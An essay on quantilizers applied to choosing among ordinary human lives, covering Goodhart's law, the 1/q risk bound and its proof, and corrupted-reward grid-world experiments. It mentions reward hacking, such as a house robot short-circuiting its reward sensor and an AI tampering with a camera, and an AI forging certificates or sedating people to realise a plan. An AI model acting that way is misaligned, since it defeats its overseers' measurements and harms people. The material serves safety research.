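# Quantilizing over a base distribution of ordinary human lives

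## Choosing among ordinary lives instead of designing the best one

A quantilizer is an artificial agent designed to limit how hard it pursues its goal. It ranks options from some familiar distribution by score and picks at random among the top few per cent, rather than searching for the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor worked out the design in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. In her design, the options are actions. MIRI's *New paper* explains that the distribution might consist of things a human could do in the agent's place, with likelier actions counting for more.

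An AI with the power to arrange how people live could apply the same rule to human lives. It would draw a sample of ordinary lives, rank them by some measure of wellbeing, and pick one at random from near the top. Nobody appears to have published this version, and the existing literature is about actions rather than whole lives. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of the discussion, describes even the original rule as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

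### Scoring a life

Suppose an AI system has wide control over people's circumstances, such as where they work, whom they meet, and what medicine they take. Its operators want these people's lives to go well but cannot write down what a good life is, so they train a scoring rule, called the evaluator, on say hundreds of thousands of descriptions of lives rated by humans. The evaluator gives each description a numerical score, which can be wrong.

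Crude evaluators already exist. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues trained video models to predict which of two silent clips, each about 14 seconds long, people would find more pleasant to watch. The best model matched the human verdict on 86.7% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. That figure somewhat overstates its ability, since the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight of nine annotators agreed, and the same model put lists of three or four clips in the right order less than half the time. Predicting the rankings from how much joy viewers reported gave 51% accuracy, while using all 27 recorded emotions gave 89.6%. So even for a few seconds of video, reported joy alone was nearly useless for predicting which clip people would prefer. The researchers discouraged anyone from deploying systems built on their data, partly because their annotators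 may not represent other cultures.

More recent evaluators work from text and predict life satisfaction, the answer people give when a survey asks how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six current language models the profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries and territories, and asked them to predict each person's answer. All six models correctly predicted higher satisfaction at higher incomes, but their predictions varied too little from person to person. The typical spread within an income group was 2.17 points among the real respondents and between 0.86 and 1.64 points in the predictions, which is 24 to 60% lower.

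Some narrowing of the predictions is unavoidable, because a best guess from a partial profile always varies less than the answers themselves. Even narrowing wouldn't affect a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking. Errors in the ranking matter much more, and Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, found many of them in four earlier models. Each model did worse than an ordinary linear regression and made its largest errors on the least satisfied people. All four gave too little weight to how free respondents felt, and three gave too much to education. In one experiment, the researchers supplied fabricated findings that tied satisfaction to hearing unicorn voices or keeping a dinosaur as a companion, among other things. Predictions from three of the models then changed gradually across a series of in-between phrasings that the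 fabricated findings had never mentioned. An evaluator with these faults would rank a well-educated person with no say over her own life too high, and its scores would depend on wording as well as facts.

### What maximising does to the score

If the AI maximises the evaluator's score, it may produce a life that scores well but is empty. For example, the evaluator might give credit for smiling, good health and high stated satisfaction because these went with lives that people rated well in its examples. The top score might then go to a man who lives alone in a comfortable flat on a mild sedative. His blood tests are excellent, and he smiles because the AI has worked out which pictures make him smile. He rates his satisfaction ten out of ten in surveys because he has little to compare his days with. He has no work because work brings bad weeks, and no close friends because friends fall ill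 or move away. His life would get the top score even though every input to the evaluator is accurate.

The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with the (apocryphal) nail factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making tiny useless ones, and then a quota for weight by making huge useless ones. Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* locates the problem at the extremes. A factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful, but one with an astronomically high output is probably bad for its owner. In the evaluator's examples, smiling people mostly had something to smile about. A wide search finds arrangements that nobody has ever lived, and in many of them people smile with less reason.

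Neth uses a small model in *Against Proxy Optimization* to show why this happens. Only happiness and beauty matter in the model, and the world's value is their sum. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of the other. If the world starts with 3 units of each, its value is 6. Maximising happiness alone raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25. The example is based on a theorem by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Under their assumptions, everything the score leaves out ends at its lowest possible value, because any resources it still used could have gone toward what the score counts.

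Neth cautions that this shows little by itself. If the world starts with 2 units of each good, the same maximiser leaves it slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, not how fast things go wrong. Maximising leaves the world worse than it started if the status quo contains a fair amount of some unmeasured good and losing all of that good would outweigh any other improvement. Human lives seem to meet these conditions easily, because most people have friendships, some privacy and a few things they are trying to get done, and an evaluator trained on ratings will miss part of that.

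A more accurate evaluator could still be dangerous to maximise. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a world with finitely many states and ask how often a scoring function may disagree with human values before maximising it can be catastrophic. If people regard no state as perfect, one disagreement is enough. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and four switch settings. The scoring function is right about three settings but gives the fourth, which causes a crash, the top score, so a strong enough optimiser picks the crash. The result shows that some functions that pass a very strict accuracy test are disastrous to maximise, but not how often training would produce one. A good test score on sampled lives is therefore not enough to justify maximising the evaluator. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason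 to build systems that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error, meaning how common very large errors are. When they are common, optimising the measure can work against the goal. When the goal has the heavier tail, a very high score still tends to mean a very good option, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls "benign Goodhart". It is hard to find out which case holds for an evaluator of lives, because the large errors would be among lives that nobody has lived or rated.

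### Searching less

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a version of this worry about an AI that proposes future worlds for human approval. Some possible worlds, which he called siren worlds, would pass any inspection while hiding enormous suffering. A wide enough search for worlds that look good will reach them, even if nobody designs one on purpose. He called a milder case marketing worlds. These hide nothing evil, but they rank at the top because they look good, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be good.

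He proposed searching less, either by choosing at random among worlds that seem acceptable or by taking the best of a limited random sample. He saw that the second option has a problem, because a thousand random worlds are very unlikely to include either a siren world or a good one, and enlarging the sample makes both more likely.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that clears some threshold and then stopping. A well-known problem is that building a maximiser can be a very effective way to clear a threshold. A less obvious problem is that lowering the threshold does nothing by itself for the goods that the score leaves out. If the score doesn't measure friendship, there is no reason to expect any in a random *possible* life that scores fairly well, unless something other than the score puts it there.

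A quantilizer first draws from a base distribution, here a probability distribution over ordinary human lives, and then selects among the lives it has drawn. People who cared about friendship, privacy and purpose shaped those lives, so the lives contain these things whether or not the evaluator detects them. MIRI presents quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing. A plain satisficer might hand control to a maximiser, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if that would be bizarre by the standards of the base distribution.

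The second ingredient is the fraction q, the share of the base distribution kept after ranking. When q is 1, the system copies ordinary life, including its misfortunes. As q shrinks towards zero, the system approaches a maximiser confined to lives within the range of the base distribution. The third ingredient is the catastrophe rate p, the share of ordinary lives that count as catastrophic under some stated definition, such as a life spent in forced labour. This share is not zero, and selection can raise it by at most a factor of 1/q, or tenfold for the top tenth.

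A numerical case from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the trade-off. The paper's example concerns the outputs of a text generator, but the numbers serve just as well for lives. Out of every hundred, 49 are good (true worth 0.9), 49 are middling (0.6) and 2 are hollow (0.4). The evaluator gives the good ones 0.62, the middling ones 0.48 and the hollow ones 0.64. It is a useful evaluator across the hundred, since it separates good from middling correctly, and its one mistake concerns a rare case. A maximiser picks the rare case every time. What happens at other settings is a matter of arithmetic:

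| Share of lives kept (q) | Hollow lives among those kept | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Keeping the half of lives that the evaluator scores highest works better than either copying ordinary life or maximising, but keeping only the top twentieth works worse than not selecting at all. The best cutoff depends on how many hollow lives the base distribution contains, and the operators cannot use the evaluator to count them because its error hides them.

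*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a flawed objective causes catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The same objective can still improve on the status quo if the agent stays close enough to a safe starting distribution of policies. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

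One could instead maximise and stop when things get worse, which Neth discusses as "chill optimization". This approach works only if somebody can tell when that happens, and in the case of the man in the flat, every available indicator is improving.

### The life and the record of it

So far "a life" has meant both the life somebody lives and the record of it (survey answers, medical files, register entries, a diary, hours of video). An evaluator receives only the record. A hidden cost is harm in a life that does not show in the score. It can arise because the record omits the harm or because the evaluator misjudges what the record contains.

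People can say they are satisfied with their lives while lacking much of what might make a life good. Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, notes that philosophers have usually recognised three theories of wellbeing: hedonism, on which pleasure and pain are what count; desire theories, on which getting what one wants counts; and objective lists of goods such as friendship and knowledge. The view that wellbeing consists in satisfaction with one's life is prominent mainly outside philosophy. Even if the man sincerely rates his life ten out of ten, a hedonist would still ask whether he feels any pleasure when he smiles, and someone with an objective list would ask whether he has friends.

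An AI that optimises can widen the gap between how a life goes and what the record of it shows. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* (2019) that developers could probably build systems that act to produce videos people rate as acceptable, and that the videos would still look fine once things had gone badly wrong. Carl Shulman, replying to him, raised the cruder possibility that the AI tampers with the camera. Controlling what reaches a sensor is often easier than improving the world in front of it. Christiano expected developers to avoid such overt failures for a long time, and was concerned instead about genuine footage that doesn't show what matters.

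If nobody optimised the survey answers in an ordinary record, a satisfaction score of nine out of ten has its usual, imperfect connection with how that person's life is going. A quantilizer preserves that connection when it draws from such records, but the connection can be lost when the AI arranges a real life to match the record. A short record (married, employed, in good health, satisfaction nine) fits a vast number of different lives. If the AI fills in the rest by searching for a high score, the unrecorded part no longer comes from the base distribution, and limiting q doesn't constrain it. To keep the protection, the unrecorded part must also arise from the same kinds of causes that produced it in the recorded lives.

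## Taylor's quantilizer applied to lives: the bound and its price

### The definition

Taylor's definition needs a set of options, each with a probability and a score. Here the options are lives, and B(x) is the probability of life x under the base distribution. The quantilizer ranks the lives by score, best first, and adds up their base probabilities in that order until the total reaches q. Every life above that point gets a new probability, Q(x), equal to B(x) divided by q, and the rest get zero.

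The cutoff usually falls partway through some life's share of the base probability. Suppose q is 0.1, the best life has a base probability of 0.06, and the second-best life has 0.08. The quantilizer picks the best life with probability 0.06/0.1, or 0.6. The same rule would give the second-best life 0.8, but only 0.4 remains, so it gets 0.4 and all the others get 0.

Nobody could write out such a list for human lives, but an AI might be able to sample lives from the base distribution. If q is 0.01, it would draw 10,000 lives, score them all, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random, with equal probability. It would then use that life as the plan for somebody's circumstances.

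### Why the bound holds

The definition implies that Q(x) never exceeds B(x)/q. A life above the cutoff has probability exactly B(x)/q, a life at the cutoff has at most that, and a life below the cutoff has probability zero.

The same limit applies to the sampling procedure, however many lives the AI draws. In N draws, life x turns up N × B(x) times on average. Each draw has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the final pick, because the AI chooses evenly among the qN lives it keeps. N cancels when these are multiplied, so the chance of picking x is at most B(x)/q. A small sample therefore lowers the score somewhat without reducing safety, provided the draws come from the base distribution.

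The bound on each life's probability also applies to the total probability of any group of lives. The group form is more useful because any single life, described in full detail, is extremely improbable. If one in 500 ordinary lives includes a long prison sentence, then at most one in 50 selected lives does when q is 0.1.

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of life x, which is zero or more. The average hidden cost of the quantilizer's pick is the sum of Q(x) × c(x) over all lives. Replacing Q(x) with B(x)/q cannot make that sum smaller, and gives the average hidden cost of ordinary lives divided by q. This step could fail if c(x) were negative for some lives, meaning that they had hidden benefits. For the catastrophe rate, let c(x) be 1 for every catastrophic life and 0 for all others. The average over ordinary lives is then p, so the quantilizer's rate is at most p/q, or 1 if p/q is greater than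 1.

MIRI gives the same result for actions: a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) gives the full proofs, also for actions. No step depends on what the options are, so the argument applies unchanged to lives.

No step depends on the evaluator either, so p/q would still be the limit even if an enemy had designed it. All the protection comes from the base distribution, so the bound is useful only if p and the average hidden cost are small there. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends Taylor's idea to agents that take many steps. It treats the base distribution as marking out the domain where the score is a good guide, and her example of such a domain is the choices that humans make.

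### When the worst case happens

Some evaluators reach the limit of p/q exactly. If an evaluator scores every catastrophic life above every other life, and p is smaller than q, the quantilizer keeps all the catastrophic lives, and they make up p/q of what it keeps. This happened with the hollow lives in the earlier example because they scored highest of all.

When p is at least q, the top fraction can consist entirely of catastrophes, so the bound gives no protection. If one ordinary life in a thousand is catastrophic, a q of 0.1 limits the risk to one in a hundred and a q of 0.01 limits it to one in ten, but a q of 0.001 doesn't limit it. A broader definition of catastrophe raises p and so weakens the bound. If operators counted severe poverty as a catastrophe and found it in a tenth of ordinary lives, the bound would give no protection even at q = 0.1.

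Most evaluators would do better than this bound. If catastrophic lives are spread evenly across the scores, their rate stays at p for any q. If they all score badly, selection removes them. But operators who don't know where the catastrophes rank can't rely on either case.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the effect of stronger selection in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model has five possible outputs, each with a base probability, a true reward and a score. With no selection, the average true reward is 0.3085. As selection by score gets stronger, the average rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because the system increasingly picks the top-scoring output, which is nearly worthless. That output has a fixed base probability, so selection can favor it only until the system always picks it, and the true reward then falls no further.

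The same model includes a case where limiting the optimisation hardly helps. When the score is badly wrong about an output close to the base distribution, even a method confined to a small family of adjustments exploits the error, and ends up with a score of 0.870 and a true reward of about 0.042. For lives, the corresponding danger is an evaluator that badly overrates something common, such as long working hours. Many ordinary lives include long working hours, so the quantilizer will still select plenty of them even at a cautious q.

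### Nothing scores higher under the same constraint

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that keeps the average hidden cost within 1/q times the ordinary average, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. The result assumes that the operators know only that hidden costs are never negative and are low, on average, in ordinary life.

The bound must hold even if all the hidden cost sits in one life, x. The ordinary average is then that cost times x's base probability, B(x), and the rule's average is the same cost times the probability the rule gives x. To stay within 1/q times the ordinary average, the rule must give x a probability of at most B(x)/q. Since x could be any life, this cap applies to every life.

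The probabilities must sum to 1, and each life x can receive at most B(x)/q. The average score is highest when the best life receives its maximum, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. This happens when the base probabilities of the chosen lives add up to q, which is where the quantilizer stops. Any other rule within these limits gives a lower-scoring life some probability that could have gone to a higher-scoring one.

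Drawing ten lives at random and taking the best is a simpler rule with the same limit, since no life can become more than ten times as likely. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a random life from the top tenth averages 1.755. Operators who use the simpler rule therefore lose about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the exact quantilizer, and many would probably accept that for the convenience.

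A rule that always picks the same life is far more dangerous, because it gives that life a probability of 1 when the base probability of any fully specified life is close to zero. There is then no useful limit on the hidden harm. As Carey points out, this also applies to systems that maximise a weighted mixture of score and resemblance to human behaviour, because they too pick a single option. Taking the best of ten avoids the problem only because the ten are drawn at random each time.

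In 2023 Alex Altair asked on LessWrong why quantilizers don't also cut off the top of the distribution, where the strangest high scorers are. If the AI discards the top 1% and picks from the next 9%, the average score falls from 1.755 to 1.65 standard deviations, assuming scores are normally distributed. The limit on risk also gets slightly worse, rising from 10 to about 11, because the same probability is spread over fewer lives. So trimming makes both the average score and the limit worse if the hidden harm could be anywhere, but it makes sense if the operators have some reason to think the harm is concentrated at the top. In the example of the hollow lives, discarding the top 2% would have removed all of them, but the operators would have had to know they were there.

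### What the extra score costs

Assuming that the scores of ordinary lives follow a bell curve gives a rough idea of the trade-off in choosing how small to make q, although the proofs don't depend on it. If score and hidden cost are both measured in standard deviations of the score among ordinary lives, and the average hidden cost in the base distribution, k, is 0.01, then the average hidden cost after selection is at most 0.01/q. Subtracting this bound from the average score of the selected lives gives a guaranteed value, which is the lowest average value the operators can expect if hidden cost is the only thing wrong with the score.

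| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Largest increase in risk | Largest average hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1× | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 10× | 0.10 | 1.655 |
| 0.026 | 2.323 | 38× | 0.385 | 1.938 |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 100× | 1.00 | 1.665 |
| 0.001 | 3.367 | 1,000× | 10.00 | −6.633 |

Going from the top tenth to the top thousandth less than doubles the average score but multiplies the possible risk by a hundred. The guaranteed value peaks at a q of about 0.026, or one life in 38. It is almost the same at 0.01 as at 0.1, so an operator who cared only about the guarantee would have no reason to choose the stronger selection. The guaranteed value falls to zero at a q of about 0.0033, and at 0.001 it is far below what copying ordinary life would give.

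Widening the pool spreads the same total hidden cost over more lives, but it also brings in lives with lower scores. Each added life raises the guaranteed value as long as its score is above the current value. The two are equal at the peak, so the guaranteed value there, 1.94, is also the score at the cutoff.

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes choosing the strength of optimisation in this way, so that an agent gets as much expected value as its knowledge of the goal allows. The agent then optimises less in unfamiliar situations. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) describes two extremes. If all options score about the same, the agent should copy the base distribution, because departing from it adds risk for no gain. If there is no hidden harm, the agent can safely maximise among the options in the base distribution. Quantilizing is useful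 when some fairly common options score much better than average.

To choose q, the operators would have to estimate k, and it seems much better to overestimate it and keep too many lives than to underestimate it and keep too few. Suppose the true k is 0.01. Operators who think it is 0.1 will choose a q of about 0.18 and get a guaranteed value of 1.39, which is a little over half a standard deviation less than they could have had. Operators who think it is 0.001 will choose a q of about 0.0033 and get a guaranteed value of roughly zero.

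A k of 0.01 is also very optimistic. Taylor later showed that k can stand for the evaluator's average error over the base distribution, and I know of no evaluator of lives whose average error is close to a hundredth of a standard deviation.

An average error of a quarter of a standard deviation would still be good, but it raises the best q to about 0.37 and lowers the guaranteed value to about 0.35.

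Real scores also tend to have a ceiling. Suppose the evaluator ranks people by their answer on a scale from zero to ten, and one person in twenty answers ten. Taylor's 2015 definition divides the remaining probability among tied lives in proportion to their base probabilities. Lowering q below 0.05 then changes nothing, because the system still picks from all the tens, and the risk rises at most twentyfold. Carey's version lets the system order tied lives in any way. With a q of 0.001, the system could then pick from only one particular fiftieth of the tens, which could raise the risk up to a thousandfold without improving the score.

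A discussion under *When to use quantilization* illustrates another assumption with a school that hires teachers by their pupils' test results. Choosing at random from the teachers above some threshold works well if the pool contains a limited amount of counterfeit performance. If every teacher already teaches to the test as hard as possible, there may be no such limit. Similarly, k would stop being small if people learned that the AI copies high-scoring lives and began to arrange their own records accordingly.

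### Is there a good life near the top?

Armstrong, who raised the problem of siren worlds, has also asked how anyone would know whether any safe option scores well. If only harmful options do, every method of pursuing the score fails, including a quantilizer, and the mistake was choosing that score. Even if some safe options score well, the operators can set q too high and get mostly mediocre options, or too low and get only harmful ones.

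He suggested giving the AI a task that people can see is easy. For example, its score might stop rising after one paperclip, and its operators might leave steel and tools nearby. Then there is surely some harmless way to get the maximum score, and probably many similar ones. He conceded that this relies on people's ability to predict what is possible.

That part of the problem is easier with lives. A base distribution of real lives contains only lives that somebody has managed to live, and plenty of them went well by almost any standard. The operators don't know whether those lives are in the top fraction, but they can check. They could draw 300 lives from the top 1% and interview the people who lived them, and their families. If they find no catastrophe, the rate in the top 1% is probably below one in a hundred. If one ordinary life in a thousand is catastrophic, the bound alone allows a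 rate of up to one in ten in the top 1%.

This check finds only the harms that interviewers can recognise. But nobody designed these lives to get past an interviewer, so the check is a fairer test than inspecting worlds that an AI has searched for.

Armstrong also considered a design that picks from the options whose scores come within some percentage of the highest score. It would work badly for lives with bell-curve scores. In a million such lives, the best would score nearly five standard deviations above the mean, and only about six would score within 10% of it. The limit on how much the design could multiply the risk would be well over a hundred thousand. The design works better with a capped score like the one for paperclips. If the cap is the level that the top tenth of lives reach, picking from the highest scorers is the same as quantilizing with q = 0.1.

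### A few bits of choice

A LessWrong contributor argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser with limited output. MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea, so the contributor judged quantilizers a failure too.

If strategies are drawn at random, with shorter ones likelier, one that takes n bits to describe turns up roughly once in 2^n draws, so a quantilizer with a q of about 1/2^n does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, in a long numbered list of random strategies, one from the top 1/2^n will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. Its number takes only slightly more than n bits to write down, so an optimiser with that much output can name a strategy that is just as good. On this reckoning, a quantilizer is about as powerful as an optimiser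 with log2(1/q) bits of output, which is 3.3 bits when q is 0.1, 6.6 when it is 0.01 and 10 when it is 0.001.

Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) arrives at a similar quantity. Its guarantee is the expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest factor by which any state becomes likelier than under the base policy. Kosoy writes that factor as the exponential of a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a quantilizer, the factor is at most 1/q, so the measure is at most log2(1/q) bits.

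So the equivalence seems right, at least roughly, but I don't think it shows what the contributor took it to show.

How much a few bits of selection can achieve depends on the base distribution. A humanoid robot that receives random motor commands will mostly twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs a q so tiny to make coffee that the bound is useless. If people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, picking from the best quarter of their attempts takes only two bits and should nearly always produce coffee.

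With ten bits of selection, an AI can pick one life out of 1,024 ordinary ones, but it can't design a new one. If lives like that of the sedated man alone in his flat occur once in a billion in the base distribution, ten bits can raise their probability to at most about one in a million, however highly the evaluator scores them. The objection succeeds against a quantilizer whose base distribution is every possible arrangement of a person's circumstances, because nothing makes that distribution safe to begin with. The calculation covers only a single selection, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

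### Large effects that cancel

Taylor worried that ordinary actions may have enormous effects, some good and some bad, which cancel on average. Copying ordinary behaviour would then be harmless overall, but a quantilizer might keep the bad effects and lose the good ones.

The bound doesn't prevent this, because k includes only harms, without subtracting benefits. If ordinary life contains huge harms and equally huge benefits, k is huge, and the limit k/q is too high to be useful.

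An evaluator that scores how well a life goes for the person living it leaves out most of that person's effects on others. Suppose one person in a hundred, perhaps a doctor who works through epidemics, does others good worth 100 standard deviations on the evaluator's scale. Another one in a hundred does equal harm, perhaps by running a factory that poisons a river. These effects average to zero.

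Now the AI picks from the top tenth, which improves the average score by 1.755. The doctor's sleepless years score badly, so suppose no life like hers gets into the top tenth, while factory owners remain at one in a hundred. The average effect on others drops from zero to −1, which cancels more than half of the improvement, although no harm has become more common. If the factory owner's comfortable life scores well and his share doubles to two in a hundred, the total is about −0.25, which is worse than copying ordinary life. The 1/q bound allows his share to reach ten in a hundred.

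Taylor was thinking of butterfly effects, the chance consequences of small events, which a superintelligent system might foresee. Every life has these too, since a missed train can determine which children are born. But an evaluator that can't foresee such consequences can't select for or against them, so they should still cancel out among the lives it picks. Visible traits that correlate with helping or harming other people, such as the doctor's exhaustion, seem to be the bigger problem when quantilizing over lives.

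Carey later proved that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, copying the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* therefore requires, among other conditions, that a quantilizer not make enormous unseen benefits rarer. Carey left open whether any realistic and important task meets these conditions.

Operators could respond by training the evaluator to score a life's effects on other people as well, which would help to the extent that the records show those effects. Taylor's paper also suggests what MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilizing, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain. For lives, that domain might be the effects on other people, and the system could select more freely over things like a person's own diet or medical care. The operators would first have to separate the parts of a life that affect other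 people from the parts that don't, which is hard because even a person's diet affects whoever cooks for them.

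## Experiments with agents that keep only the best-scoring fraction

Two groups of researchers have tried quantilizers, one in a simulated grid world and the other in video games. Both experiments were small, and neither used human lives as the base distribution. But they test what happens when the score is wrong, and the researchers also published theory on when quantilizing is better than copying or maximising.

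### Rewards that may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from unreliable rewards. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. A state is corrupt if the two differ. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

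If any state may be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well. For every such world, there is another with the same observed rewards but inverted true rewards. An agent that sees only the observed rewards behaves identically in both, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Everitt and colleagues therefore limited the number of corrupt states. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, with at least half of the states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

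Even in this easy world, a reward maximiser can get almost no true reward, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. A more careful agent, which treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, can do equally badly. It chooses the state whose observed reward it considers the best sign of a good state, but it can't tell whether that state is corrupt.

The quantilizer visits every state, lists those whose observed reward reaches some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt, the threshold with the best guarantee is about 0.968, and at least 316 states reach it. At most 10 of these, or about 3%, are corrupt, so the agent has at least about a 97% chance of a true reward of 0.968 or more. Its average true reward is at least about 0.94, compared with at most 1 for a perfectly informed agent.

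Randomness helps here because corrupt states are not scattered at random. If they were, a maximiser would seldom land on one. In cases like the shower, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers.

For the experiment, Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps, with these average true rewards:

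| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (Q-learning) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which randomises each action but favours high scores | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The maximiser spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did far better with two or four goals. All three thresholds lie between the reward of an empty tile and that of a goal, so each should leave the agent to choose from the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt one. Picking evenly among these tiles would give an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these averages. With one goal and a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8,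 the average is too low to be bad luck over 100 runs, so the agent evidently did not pick evenly.

Individual runs also vary widely around the averages, because an agent that settles on one tile gets either 0.9 or nothing for most of the run. With four goals, an agent that picks evenly among the tiles still chooses the corrupt one one time in five. A quantilizer over lives could likewise do well on average over many people while giving a few of them a bad life.

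Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilizing when the agent can't cross-check its rewards. If it can learn about a state from elsewhere, such as from stories or from people's careful judgements in the laboratory, false readings are much less likely to mislead it. When at most two vantage points are corrupt, the majority of five reports on a state must be right. For the sedated man in his flat, this would mean asking his sister and his former colleagues as well as the man himself. The proof assumes that every honest report is exactly right, and his sister's may not be. But an evaluator that draws on several people's accounts of a life seems safer than one that relies only on the account of the person living it, and operators could also quantilize.

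### Choosing a life and bringing it about

The grid-world quantilizer picks a state and then goes there "by random walking or otherwise". The route is harmless because the agent can only walk. Taylor's original quantilizer picks actions, so its bound covers what the agent does. A quantilizer over lives is closer to the grid-world agent, so the 1/q bound limits which life the AI picks for somebody but not what the AI does to bring that life about.

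Suppose the AI picks the ordinary life of a married schoolteacher who lives near her parents. To give this life to a particular woman, the AI could tell her about a training course and a vacancy in her home town. Or it could forge her certificates, get the present teacher dismissed and break up her current relationship so that she moves back. The AI drew the same life with the same probability in both cases, but some of the harm in the second falls on people whose lives it wasn't arranging.

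*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* distinguishes consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, from objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do. Because a consequentialist objective scores outcomes, it can reward an AI for curing cancer when nobody knows how, but it can also reward methods that nobody would have approved. Once the AI has picked the teacher's life, "make this woman's life match the description" is a consequentialist objective. The random draw happened before the AI began pursuing that match, so it does not weaken the pursuit.

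The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the grid works as before. If it acts at random, it will hardly ever write a change that gets accepted, so serious damage requires competence. An AI that can bring about a chosen life in the real world must be quite competent, so its methods are more worrying than the grid-world agent's.

Picking actions instead of states can also fail if many actions lead to the same state. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to an honest state with an observed reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of exactly 1. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks between the two states at random has an even chance of avoiding it. Similarly, if an evaluator overrates sedation, an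 AI could find hundreds of drugs and pretexts for sedating people, and choosing among them at random would still lead to sedation. Taylor's version avoids this problem to the extent that it weights actions by how often people take them, since people rarely sedate each other to improve their lives.

The AI could also limit its choice of both the life and the method. It would sample a life from the top fraction q, then sample a method from the fraction r most likely to work among the ordinary ways people help each other into such a life. No combination of life and method would then be more than 1/(q × r) times as likely as in the base distribution. If q and r are both 0.1, the limit is 100 times.

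Ordinary methods seldom produce a particular life. If one in a thousand plans from careers advisers ends with the teaching job, the marriage and the house near the parents, r has to be about 0.001 for the AI to have much hope of success, and the limit rises to 10,000. Operators could make success easier by accepting a rougher match, but the AI would then have less influence over whether the life turns out well. No setting seems to give precise control over people's lives while keeping the AI's methods ordinary.

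### When lives hide benefits as well as harms

Taylor's proof that no other rule scores higher under the same limit relies on the assumption that a life may have hidden harms but no hidden benefits. Carey dropped this assumption and defined an option's worth as its visible score plus a hidden value, which can be positive or negative. A set of demonstrations is k-adequate if their hidden value averages at least −k. A teacher can then leave something out of the instructions, as long as the demonstrations show it. For lives, this means that the way people already live must include whatever the evaluator misses.

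Suppose that hidden value never exceeds some ceiling c. Each life's shortfall from the ceiling is then never negative, and the shortfall averages at most k + c in ordinary life. By the usual argument, it averages at most (k + c)/q after selection. The guaranteed value is therefore the average score plus c, minus (k + c)/q. Carey shows that quantilizing still has the best guarantee of any strategy in this case.

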